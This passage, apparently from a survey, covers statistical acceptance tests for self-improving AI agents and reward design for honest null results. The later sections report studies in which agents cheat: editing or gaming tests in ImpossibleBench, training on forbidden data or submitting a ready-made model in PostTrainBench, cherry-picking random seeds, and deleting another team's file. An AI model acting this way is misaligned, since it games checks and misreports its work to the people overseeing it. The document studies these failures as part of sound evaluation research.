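The 5% guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so errors can still accumulate over many candidates. It also assumes that the problems weren't used to design the candidate. The loop reused the same 40 problems throughout, and ZayxShawn treats the effect of that reuse as an empirical question outside the theory.

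### Algorithms that may find no solution

Reinforcement learning had acceptance tests of this kind years before language-model agents. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as which advertisement to show a visitor, and a bad new policy can cost money or do harm before anyone notices. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed an algorithm that returns either a new policy or the answer "No Solution Found". The user chooses a minimum performance, which could be that of the current policy, and a permitted error rate δ. The algorithm then works like this:

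1. Put a fifth of the recorded data in one set and the rest in another.
2. Search the smaller set for a single candidate policy that seems likely to perform well and to pass the test.
3. Use the larger set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. Return the candidate if this bound is at least the required minimum. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The search can try any number of policies, but the algorithm tests only one of them. If it tested two on the same data and returned either one that passed, its error rate could be as high as 2δ.

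The algorithm can test a new policy without running it. It weights each outcome recorded under the old policy by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions, relative to the old one. If the new policy is twice as likely to produce a recorded sequence of actions, that sequence's result counts double. When the two policies differ a lot, a few sequences can get very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy.

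Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the bound. The safest makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In simulations with a 5% permitted error rate, it made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size, so it was much stricter than necessary. A method based on resampling the data had an error rate close to 5% but doesn't guarantee that limit. A stricter bound makes the algorithm reject good policies more often, and they acknowledge that their guarantees usually require more data than ordinary methods. The guarantee also covers only one search. In *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected the bound on the chance of an error across k searches to k × δ, where δ is the permitted error rate for one search.

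Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to harms other than poor performance. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines a measure g of bad behaviour, where a value above zero is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

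The 2015 algorithm is roughly the special case in which the only bad behaviour is a drop in performance.

In one example, an ordinary algorithm and a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find a safe improvement with one to five months of data. With too little data, it left the existing treatment in place.

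Thomas and colleagues report how often their algorithms return a solution as well as how often the solutions break the rules, because an algorithm that always answered "no solution found" would never propose a harmful treatment. An acceptance test for an improvement loop also needs two figures, how often it accepts a change and how often it accepts one wrongly, because a test that rejects everything has no false acceptances.

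*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds "no solution found" as a possible result in a system of agents that edit their own instructions and tools. The full design combines a PACE-like test with limits on the total error. But the test took so long that Sengupta left it out of the live runs on software problems. The reported gains, from 24 to 28 and from 29 to 34 problems solved out of 52, therefore provide no evidence about the test.

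### The agent that withdrew its edits

The largest agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* ran its own acceptance tests and kept an edit on only one of its four nights. The agent is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 language model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation, and its edits change its own weights. It wasted about a third of its steps by reasoning until it reached the length limit without choosing an action.

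Several parts of the procedure make it harder for the agent to fool itself:

- The edited and unedited versions do the same tasks with the same random seeds.
- If the difference is within two standard errors, the report that the agent receives calls it noise.
- The agent can request one final confirmation, on 256 tasks that it could not use earlier that night.
- It keeps the edit only if the fault has clearly become less common and the share of completed tasks has not clearly fallen.

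On the successful night, the agent first edited two parts of the network, with no clear effect. It then edited an earlier layer, which seemed to make the replies longer, so it reversed the direction of the edit. This produced a clear improvement, but on new tasks the effect was again within the noise. The agent compared four strengths, found that stronger edits shortened the replies more, and settled on a moderate one.

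In a much larger test on separate tasks, the share of wasted steps fell by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 6.3 in the confirmation. The results are this close partly by luck, but the confirmation was not biased towards a high score, because the agent had not used the confirmation tasks to choose the edit. The share of tasks completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 1.9 to 5.2 points.

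Two nights later, the same agent tried another edit that seemed to raise the number of completed tasks, although never by more than two standard errors. The confirmation test showed no improvement, so the agent withdrew the edit and wrote that the practice gains were probably overfitting. A keep-if-better rule would probably have accepted the edit based on the practice results.

Two smaller versions of the model each ran for one night. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran 15 paired tests of its edit and withdrew the edit after 14 of them clearly counted against it. The 9-billion-parameter agent changed two parts of its network and never requested a test. When the agent's turns ran out, the procedure ran the final confirmation anyway, and the edit failed.

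## Limiting false acceptances over a whole run

A test like PACE wrongly accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent at most 5% of the time, but a loop repeats the test for every candidate. A run of 200 rounds with eight candidates each makes 1,600 comparisons. If every candidate were exactly as good as the incumbent, a test with a 5% error rate would pass about 80 of them.

The designer can limit false acceptances over a whole run by setting an *error budget*, the maximum allowed probability of even one false acceptance, and giving each test a share of it. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several errors happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, even when the tests are not independent. The run therefore stays within budget if the shares add up to no more than the total.

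The Bonferroni correction gives every test an equal share of the error budget, so the designer has to know the number of tests in advance. A loop with no planned end needs shares that shrink. If the budget is δ, the k-th test can get δ/[k(k+1)]. These shares add up to δ, because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and the intermediate terms cancel. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%.

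### The Ladder

An error budget works only if each test is valid, and adaptive reuse of an evaluation set can break that condition. Blum and Hardt addressed reuse in 2015 with the Ladder, a method for running competition leaderboards. For each submission, it does the following:

1. Measure the submission's error on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the best published error by more than a set margin, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
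3. Otherwise, publish the old best error again.

Entrants whose submissions miss the margin learn only that they missed it. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.05 allows only about 20 published improvements, however many submissions arrive. The leaderboard reveals only the dates and values of those improvements. Blum and Hardt count the possible sequences of improvements, then apply the bound for fixed classifiers to every submission that any of those sequences could lead to. With k submissions and n examples, the leaderboard's worst-case error scales as the cube root of log(kn)/n, compared with √(k/n) for a leaderboard that publishes every score.

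The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 100 submissions and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 15 percentage points even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments. Under the random-guess attack described earlier, its published score was off by no more than the best guess would be by chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's. There was little overfitting in that competition, so the replay mainly shows that withholding scores did the entrants little harm.

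The Ladder keeps the best published score close to the truth, but it does not ensure that every accepted change is an improvement. The version used in the experiments requires a margin of one standard error, which a worthless submission would pass about 15% of the time, and it does not correct for repeated tests.

The protection also assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten agents that share what they learn but have separate records on the same evaluation set would be in a similar position to one entrant with ten accounts.

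### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and an error budget for the whole run. Their procedure is:

1. Propose changes and screen them on development data.
2. Choose one candidate and freeze it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Reserve this test's share of the budget before seeing any results.
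4. Compare the two versions on fresh data, and accept the candidate only if it passes at that level.
5. Record the share as spent, even if the test failed or crashed.

If every test is valid, the probability that the run ever accepts a change that brings no improvement is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, true performance never falls during the run, though the run may make no progress.

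Shrinking the budget for false acceptances also reduces power, the chance of accepting a real improvement. Suppose a candidate wins 55% of the comparisons in which exactly one version succeeds, and each test can use up to 512 such comparisons. Wu and colleagues calculate that their betting test accepts this candidate 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time if it is the tenth candidate tested under the shrinking budget. No test using the same data could accept it more than 73% of the time at the 5% level, or 15% at the tenth test's level.

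In simulations, the whole-run budget added very little protection. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated loops of 40 rounds in each of four settings, with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful candidates. False acceptances occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the whole-run budget, and in 3.35% to 3.95% with a plain 5% test for each candidate. The plain test's rate was already below 5% for the whole run because a quick screen removed many worthless candidates and the betting test was stricter than its nominal level. Nearly all of the extra false acceptances were changes with no effect. Harmful changes were accepted in at most one run in 2,000.

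The loops with the whole-run budget also ended with lower performance than those with the plain 5% test in all four settings. The difference was about 4% where large improvements were available, but where the largest available gains were small, the loops with the whole-run budget made only a quarter as much progress.

A second experiment used a small numerical problem with known answers. A loop that kept any change that scored better on eight examples accepted a harmful change in 76.5% of runs. Its final success rate was 75.8%, compared with 77.7% under the whole-run budget. But the plain 5% test also made no errors in 2,000 runs, and it reached the same success rate as the whole-run budget with slightly less data. Testing candidates helped in this experiment, but the whole-run budget added no measurable benefit over the plain test.

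Wu and colleagues also ran a short loop on a real image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on development data and 11.9 on confirmation data, so the loop accepted it. The second gained 0.43 points on development data but lost 0.02 on confirmation data, so the loop kept the incumbent. On a final set of 12,804 images used in neither decision, the rejected candidate beat the incumbent by only 0.04 points.

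Earlier results for the method deserve less weight. Wu and colleagues now classify their older training runs as exploratory. In two cases, CIFAR-10 and a simulated lunar lander, the plots marked changes as accepted although the plotted bounds did not support accepting them.

A budget that shrinks forever also limits how long a loop can keep improving. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of tests, acceptances eventually stop if each test can use only a fixed amount of data and the shares of the budget have a finite sum. Their proof gives no useful estimate of when that happens, and the loss of power in the first few dozen tests matters far more in practice.

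### REUSE and the count of possible histories

Fresh data for every test is expensive, so Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to test every candidate on the same evaluation set. The agent that proposes changes may use development data freely, but the only thing it learns from the evaluation set is whether each candidate was accepted or rejected.

A hypothetical history, such as "the loop accepted candidate 2 in round 5 and nothing else before round 100", completely determines which candidates the agent would propose in round 100, given its development data and random choices. The evaluation set isn't needed to work them out, so comparing one of those candidates with the incumbent is an ordinary test of two fixed programs. The loop follows only one history, but no one knows in advance which, so REUSE divides its budget over all possible histories.

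Suppose each round has K candidates, and the loop has accepted p changes before round t. Those acceptances could have happened in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p items from t−1. Each acceptance could have been any of K candidates. With a total budget of α, each comparison in round t gets

α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)].

The first two factors divide the budget across rounds and numbers of acceptances, like the shrinking shares above. The others count the histories and the candidates in the current round.

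For α = 0.05, eight candidates per round, round 100 and three earlier acceptances, the calculation is

0.05 / (10,100 × 20 × 156,849 × 4,096) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

REUSE uses half of this for the decision to accept and half for a lower limit on the size of the gain. If d is the fraction of tasks on which exactly one version succeeds, the smallest gain that it can reliably detect with n tasks is roughly

√(2d × ln(2/budget) / n).

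The logarithm makes tiny budgets much less costly than they look. With d at 10%, the formula gives:

| Round | Earlier acceptances | Budget per comparison | Smallest gain, 2,000 tasks | Smallest gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 3 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 6 | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 7.2 points | 3.2 points |

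From the first row to the third, the budget shrinks by a factor of about four trillion, while the gain a candidate needs slightly more than doubles. A gain of six points is still a lot, because with 2,000 tasks the two versions disagree on about 200, and the candidate has to win nearly 160 of them.

Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct an agent that is told only whether each candidate was accepted or rejected, and it still defeats a large class of looser rules. The agent submits many slightly better candidates, each with a different useless quirk. The real gains are so small that a candidate passes only if its quirk happens to suit the evaluation set, so each acceptance identifies a lucky quirk. The agent then combines all the lucky quirks in one candidate with no real gain, which also passes. A normal agent wouldn't do this deliberately, and the proof uses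 graded scores rather than pass or fail, so it doesn't show that every practical loop needs thresholds this high.

### Seventy-five false acceptances and the same final score

Sun and colleagues compared several acceptance rules on the forest-cover task described earlier, running each rule 30 times at each evaluation-set size. Final gains are in percentage points on held-out data, and false acceptances are totals over the 30 runs.

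| Rule | Final gain, 2,000 examples | False acceptances, 2,000 examples | Final gain, 10,000 examples | False acceptances, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better, best of eight | 7.04 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

Keep-if-better made 75 false acceptances with the smaller evaluation set and still finished level with REUSE. This is evidence against the idea that false acceptances ruin a search. The worst of them lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points, and there were large gains to find, so a loop could recover from a small loss in accuracy.

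The 5% test also led to false acceptances in fewer runs than a simple calculation would predict. With up to 1,600 comparisons per run, almost every run could have had one, but only 4 of the 30 did. This is probably because most candidates were clearly worse than the incumbent, which made them far less likely to pass than candidates as good as it.

REUSE's success is harder to interpret because its search also differed. The other rules used the evaluation set in every round. REUSE let the agent build up a draft over many rounds using 20,000 development examples, and submitted the draft to the evaluation set only when it looked clearly better. In a repeat with ten new seeds, REUSE submitted about four drafts per run. With one candidate per submission, the fourth submission after three acceptances gets a budget of about 1 in 8,000, far more than 4 in 10¹⁶. The decision uses half of that budget,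 which makes its threshold about twice as lenient as the Bonferroni test's in the same experiment.

Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round. It made no false acceptances but accepted only 1.0 changes per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 under the Bonferroni correction. Much of the gap between 7.02 and 2.35 points therefore seems to come from developing drafts on separate data and submitting rarely, rather than from how REUSE divides its budget.

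The runs behind the equal averages also differed. With 2,000 examples, four REUSE runs gained about 10 points, and the other 26 averaged about 6.5. No run under any other rule that Sun and colleagues tested gained more than 7.44 points. The drafts may have let the agent combine several edits that would not have passed separately. The difference between the two rules' averages is also uncertain by about half a point in either direction.

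Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of the final test in a smaller experiment. They cut the development set to 500 examples and let through any draft that looked even slightly better, so that bad drafts would reach the evaluation set. Without the final test, the loop made six false acceptances in ten runs. With it, the loop made none, rejecting all nine drafts that were no better than the incumbent. The two versions' final performance was again too close to tell apart.

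So on this task, someone who wants only a good final program has little reason to prefer REUSE to keep-if-better. REUSE is more useful to someone who wants to know which changes worked. Keep-if-better accepted 13 changes per run and overstated its final gain, while REUSE accepted 3.2 with no measurable overstatement. REUSE can also give a guaranteed minimum for the total gain without held-out data, by comparing the final program directly with the original. That minimum averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 with 10,000.

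The result may not carry over to a loop with few real gains left. In the PACE experiments, keep-if-better made the smallest model worse when few real gains remained.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

A loop that accepts 50 changes may tolerate one bad one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) therefore limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. Its method, TRUST, allows more error as the loop accepts more changes, because one mistake is a smaller share of five acceptances than of two.

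With the default settings, a total budget q and T planned rounds, a candidate that follows R acceptances is tested at the level

(q/T) × (R + 1).

If q is 10% and there are 50 rounds, the first candidate is tested at a level of 0.2%, and a candidate that follows four acceptances is tested at 1%. REUSE instead becomes stricter after each acceptance. TRUST also has a language model judge how promising each candidate looks and adjust that candidate's share of the budget. The test remains valid because the judgement comes before the candidate's results.

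Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models that rewrote their own instructions and tools. Under keep-if-better, 45.6% of the accepted changes made the agent no better, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. The largest drop in performance during a run averaged 5.0 points under keep-if-better and 0.05 under TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the rules they compared, at 24.8 points. Avoiding false acceptances can improve the final result as well as the log. The forest-cover experiment did not show this improvement in the final result.

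In TRUST, the agent can see earlier results from the evaluation set, so its new candidates may score too well there. The guarantee holds only if this bias does not exceed an upper limit that the user has to guess, and nothing in the loop's own results would show that the limit had been exceeded.

TRUST also tests only whether a candidate is worse by more than a chosen tolerance. This makes real improvements easier to accept, but it could also allow a series of small losses, each within the tolerance. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied the same problem in updates to medical software and called it *bio-creep*.

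### How a rising average can hide a lost skill

All the rules so far are based on a candidate's average score. If an agent does six kinds of task, a large gain on five can hide a large loss on the sixth. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) describes a loop that edited a model's instructions. One accepted edit raised the average success rate from 39% to 61%, while success on simple geometry problems fell from 29% to 8%. A test of the average would correctly accept this edit, even though it left the model worse for anyone who relied on it for geometry.

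TAME stands for tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data, the four choices that define an acceptance rule in Hamm and Zhang's framework. It accepts a candidate only if two conditions hold:

- The average score beats the incumbent's by at least the margin.
- In every category, the score is no more than the tolerance below a reference level, called the *anchor*.

If the anchor is the incumbent's score in that category, which is the most obvious choice, small losses can add up. Suppose there are two categories, the tolerance is 5 points and the margin is 1 point. Each edit lowers the first category by 5 points and raises the second by 7, so the average rises by 1 and the edit passes. After 14 such edits, the average is 14 points higher and the first category is 70 points lower. Every edit passes because the anchor falls along with the incumbent's score.

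A fixed anchor prevents this. Hamm and Zhang propose using either the category's score at the start of the run or the best score measured in that category for any accepted version. Suppose the anchor is the starting score, and let ε be the largest error in any measured category score.

1. The measured starting score is at most ε below the true starting level.
2. An accepted version's measured score is at most the tolerance below the measured starting score.
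3. Its true score is at most ε below its measured score.

Therefore, no category can fall more than the tolerance plus 2ε below its true starting level, no matter how many edits the loop accepts. The best-score anchor gives the same limit relative to the best level reached.

Hamm and Zhang tested these rules with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that both solved the tasks and rewrote its own instructions. They ran each rule 15 times, with 50 proposed edits per run. They counted a category as lost if it fell more than 20 points below its starting level in any version the loop put into use.

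| Rule | Average gain in points | Edits accepted per run | Runs that lost a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 44 | 9.7 | 7 of 15 |
| Margin on the average, no anchor | 40 | 5.1 | 6 of 15 |
| Incumbent as anchor | 34 | 4.1 | 0 of 15 |
| Start as anchor | 37 | 5.2 | 0 of 15 |
| Best score as anchor | 34 | 3.6 | 0 of 15 |

Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category. In all 13, the average was above its starting level when the loss appeared, and in seven of them the first accepted edit caused the loss. Later edits repaired all of these losses, so an evaluation of only the final instructions would have missed them. A temporary loss doesn't matter if people deploy only the final version, but if each accepted version goes straight to users, some of them get one that can't do a category such as geometry.

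The anchors prevented these losses but reduced average gain by 6 to 10 points relative to keep-if-better (the table's figures are rounded). Hamm and Zhang chose tasks that conflict strongly, so both the losses and the reduction in gain would probably be smaller in many other settings. Four acceptances per run are too few for small losses to accumulate, which may be why the incumbent anchor did as well as the fixed ones. In longer simulations with strong conflict between categories, the incumbent anchor lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the fixed anchors.

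The margin serves a separate purpose, which is to keep the average from drifting down. In another experiment, Hamm and Zhang started from instructions that already scored 78%, so that few real gains remained. With no margin, 54 of 120 accepted edits brought no gain, and the average fell more than two points below an earlier value in 7 of 10 runs. With a margin of one standard error, none of the ten runs had such a drop, and the final gain was about the same.

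These experiments used far too little data for TAME's formal guarantee to be useful. With six categories, 100 fresh tasks per category and a 5% error budget over 50 decisions, ε is about 23 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the guarantee allows a category to lose about 51 points. Limiting the loss to 10 points would take about 8,600 fresh tasks per category at every decision, or about 430,000 per category over the run. If the loop reuses one evaluation set and reveals only its decisions, as REUSE does, about 24,000 tasks per category are enough for a run with up to five acceptances.

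In practice, the anchors worked with much less data than that, because the formulas assume the worst case. But a designer who uses less data than the formulas require has only experimental evidence that the anchors will work, with no guarantee.

### What the guarantees assume

REUSE's guarantee requires that nothing except the accept or reject decisions passes from the evaluation set to the search. An agent that can read the scores in a log file breaks this condition, and so does a person who rewrites the agent's instructions after seeing the scores. If the language model's training data included the evaluation tasks, the condition is broken before the run begins. Starting a second run on the same evaluation set with a new 5% budget also breaks it if the second run builds on the first run's results. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues require that a restart not reset the count of tests.

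The agent must not be able to change the test either. Wu and colleagues keep the scoring code, the confirmation data and the budget record in a part of the system that no candidate can edit. If the evaluation changes during the run, or users' tasks change, a pass under the old test no longer shows that the new version is better.

A test can also be valid for one trained model but not for the script that produced it. As explained earlier, more test examples can't show whether an edited training script or the random seed made a model better. To certify a script, Wu and colleagues therefore count each pair of training runs, one with each version of the script, as a single observation.

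The guarantees cover only what the evaluation measures. Hamm and Zhang point out that an agent may have two safeguards against the same failure. Removing one would not change any score, so every rule in their framework would allow it, and a later edit could then disable the other in situations that no test covers. If a language model does the scoring and has an unknown bias, the guarantee for each category no longer holds.

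An error budget limits wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections. Under the assumptions of the worked example, REUSE would almost never accept a real gain of three points in round 100, after three acceptances and with 2,000 tasks. A long series of rejections late in a run is therefore very weak evidence that nothing is left to improve. Showing that nothing is left would take a separate equivalence test.

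## Rewards that pay only for gains, and rewards that pay for a correct null result

An error budget limits which changes a loop accepts, but it doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve. If the agent is rewarded only when the loop accepts a change, it gets no reward for correctly reporting that nothing worked, however good the test is. A designer who wants such reports has to change the reward, and a small payoff table is enough to work out what different rewards encourage.

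### When claiming a gain pays

Suppose an agent has finished a search and assigns probability p to its best candidate being a real improvement. It can claim a gain or report that it found none. The reward is G for a true claim and N for a report of no gain, where N is less than G. The penalty for a false claim is L.

1. On average, a claim earns pG − (1 − p)L.
2. Claiming is better than reporting no gain if pG − (1 − p)L > N.
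3. Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > N + L, so claiming pays when

p > (N + L)/(G + L).

If N and L are both zero, the threshold is zero, and the agent should claim a gain however unlikely it is. If the reward for a true claim is 10 and the penalty for a false one is 10, the threshold is 50%. Adding a reward of 4 for a report of no gain raises it to 70%. If null reports earn nothing, a threshold of 95% requires a penalty of 190, which is 19 times the reward for a true claim.

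An agent can collect a flat payment for null reports without doing any work. The designer can instead pay N only when the null report is correct. A null report then earns (1 − p)N on average, and the threshold for claiming a gain becomes (N + L)/(G + N + L).

Rewarding a correct null result helps less than one might expect. A well-tuned system usually has no improvements left to find, so an agent that reports "nothing" without searching will usually be right.

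### When an agent does best by not searching

Let q be the probability, before any search, that a real gain exists. Each search lowers the net reward by c. It detects a real gain with probability equal to its power, and if there is none, it produces a false alarm with probability α. We assume q is so low that claiming a gain without searching is not worthwhile.

- Reporting nothing without searching earns (1 − q)N.
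- Searching and reporting the result earns q × power × G + (1 − q) × [(1 − α)N − αL] − c.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the agent does best by not searching when

q × power × G < c + (1 − q) × α × (N + L).

Raising N can't fix this. When there is nothing to find, the idle agent always receives N and the agent that searched nearly always does, so N almost cancels out of the comparison between them. The small remainder favours the idle agent, because only the agent that searched can lose N by raising a false alarm.

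A penalty M for missing a real gain does help, because it falls mostly on agents that didn't look. The full table of payoffs is then:

| | The gain is real | There is no gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims a gain | +G | −L |
| Agent reports no gain | −M | +N |

In both formulas, G becomes G + M. As an example, let G = 10, L = 10, N = 4 and c = 1, with a 10% chance that a gain exists, 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The average payoffs are:

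| | M = 0 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Report nothing without searching | 3.60 | 1.60 |
| Search and report the result | 2.77 | 2.37 |
| Claim a gain without searching | −8.00 | −8.00 |
| Confidence needed for a claim to pay | 58% | 32% |

The penalty makes searching the agent's best choice, but if it were below about 10.4, the agent would do better not to search.

However, the penalty also lowers the threshold for claiming to 32%, so an agent would now claim gains that it thinks are probably not real. Raising L to 38 brings the threshold back to 58%, but the agent then earns only 1.11 by searching, which is again less than it earns by staying idle. Cutting the test's false-alarm rate to 1% solves the problem. This takes about 60% more data, but even if the deduction for searching rises in proportion, the agent earns about 2.0 by searching and 1.6 by staying idle.

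The agent's choices depend only on two sums, G + M and N + L. A reward of 4 for a correct null report and a penalty of 10 for a false claim therefore have the same effect as a reward of 14 and no penalty. A designer can avoid penalties and get the same behaviour by raising the reward for correct null reports.

All of this requires checking whether the gain was real. A larger test on fresh data can check a single candidate well enough. A report that a whole search space contains no improvement is much harder to check, unless the designer built the task with a known answer.

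The table also assumes an agent that maximises its average reward. It indicates what behaviour training with a given reward would favour, but earlier training also affects how language models behave, so their behaviour has to be measured.

### What agents do when no honest success is possible

An agent with no real gain to offer can report a null result and receive N, or cheat and receive G if it isn't caught. If the evaluator catches cheating with probability d and imposes a penalty F, cheating has the higher expected reward when (1 − d)G − dF > N. If null reports earn nothing and there is no penalty, this holds unless detection is certain.

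In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) put models of that time in roughly this position. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. One version changed a single expected answer, and the other added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed must have cheated. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code tailored to pass them.

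On the multi-file tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one answer was wrong and 54% when two tests conflicted. On small single-file problems with one wrong answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

On the small problems, the cheating rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the tests conflicted, GPT-5's rate was as high as 92% under loose instructions, but fell to 1% when the model was instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

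One reason may be that the loop had no way to accept the answer "this can't be done". The strict instructions told the agent to stop, but the loop required a fixed number of turns and returned the failed tests after each unsuccessful submission. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate started at about half and changed much less.

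The agents received no reward for using this option. Even so, giving the two OpenAI models a way to report a null result removed most of their cheating. Flagging was always correct on these tasks, so a model that gives up too easily would also score well. But Zhong and colleagues found only a small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks.

Letting models retry, as an improvement loop does, slightly increased both honest work and cheating. Across all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

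### Rule-breaking on PostTrainBench

Real improvement tasks usually leave some room for honest gains. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small base model for a particular benchmark. The agent must not train on the benchmark's test data or submit a different model, and a language model audits each run for violations.

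The audits of newly added agents produced 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. It also had the highest overall score, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts. The evidence for that pattern is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations.

Two violations followed long stretches of failure. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model after its attempts at training had produced only garbage, and wrote this reason in its script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early on that it was not allowed to generate training data with a certain paid service, but did so after about four and a half hours of failed training. The rule was probably no longer in its working memory by then.

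A run that breaks the rules receives the score of the untrained base model, so the penalty only lowers the score of agents that achieved a real gain. An agent that found no improvement could honestly submit the base model and get the same score, so it has little reason to follow the rules. If its training made the model worse, being caught would even give it a higher score than submitting the trained model.

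PostTrainBench uses these scores to rank agents, so they may not have influenced how the agents behaved. They would matter more as a training reward. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of similar tasks for training agents. A designer could give violations a lower score than the base model's, but an honest agent would then lose more points whenever the auditor wrongly flagged it.

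Shi and colleagues, whose study of agents' verdicts was discussed earlier, also looked for rule-breaking in 91 PostTrainBench runs, some by newer models. Their method flagged 23 runs. The benchmark's auditors found cheating in 11 of the 90 runs they ruled on, and the method flagged 10 of those 11.

The auditors looked only for test data in the training set and for forbidden models, whereas Shi and colleagues also counted other ways of inflating a score. On the tasks where any agent broke the rules, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did so only four times between them. In three of those cases, the agent reran one recipe with different random seeds and kept the best score. Any gain from this is luck, and auditors looking for contaminated data would miss it. A keep-if-better rule does much the same thing whenever an agent proposes a change that has no effect, so following the rule can produce the result that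 Shi and colleagues count as cheating.

Cheating rates differed more between tasks than the payoff argument alone would predict. Agents broke the rules in 10 of 14 runs on BFCL, a test of whether models can call software functions correctly, and in none of 15 runs on AIME, a mathematics competition. Yet in Rank and colleagues' results, agents made their largest gains on BFCL, where Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 1.5% to 75.9%. On AIME, it raised the average from 1.7% to 5.0%. If a lack of honest success were enough to cause cheating, AIME should have had the most.

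Having an easy opportunity seems to matter at least as much. BFCL's test questions are online under a label that suggests they are training data, so some of the violations may have begun as mistakes.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

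| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences among the best models are uncertain. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is too large for noise to plausibly explain, so training capable agents does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

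These rates aren't comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*, because the tasks are ordinary and Gray Swan counts some behaviour that has little to do with scores. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using. A model that cheats in 1% of ordinary tasks could cheat much more often in a loop that still requires another gain after the honest ones have run out.

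### Threats and rejected cheats

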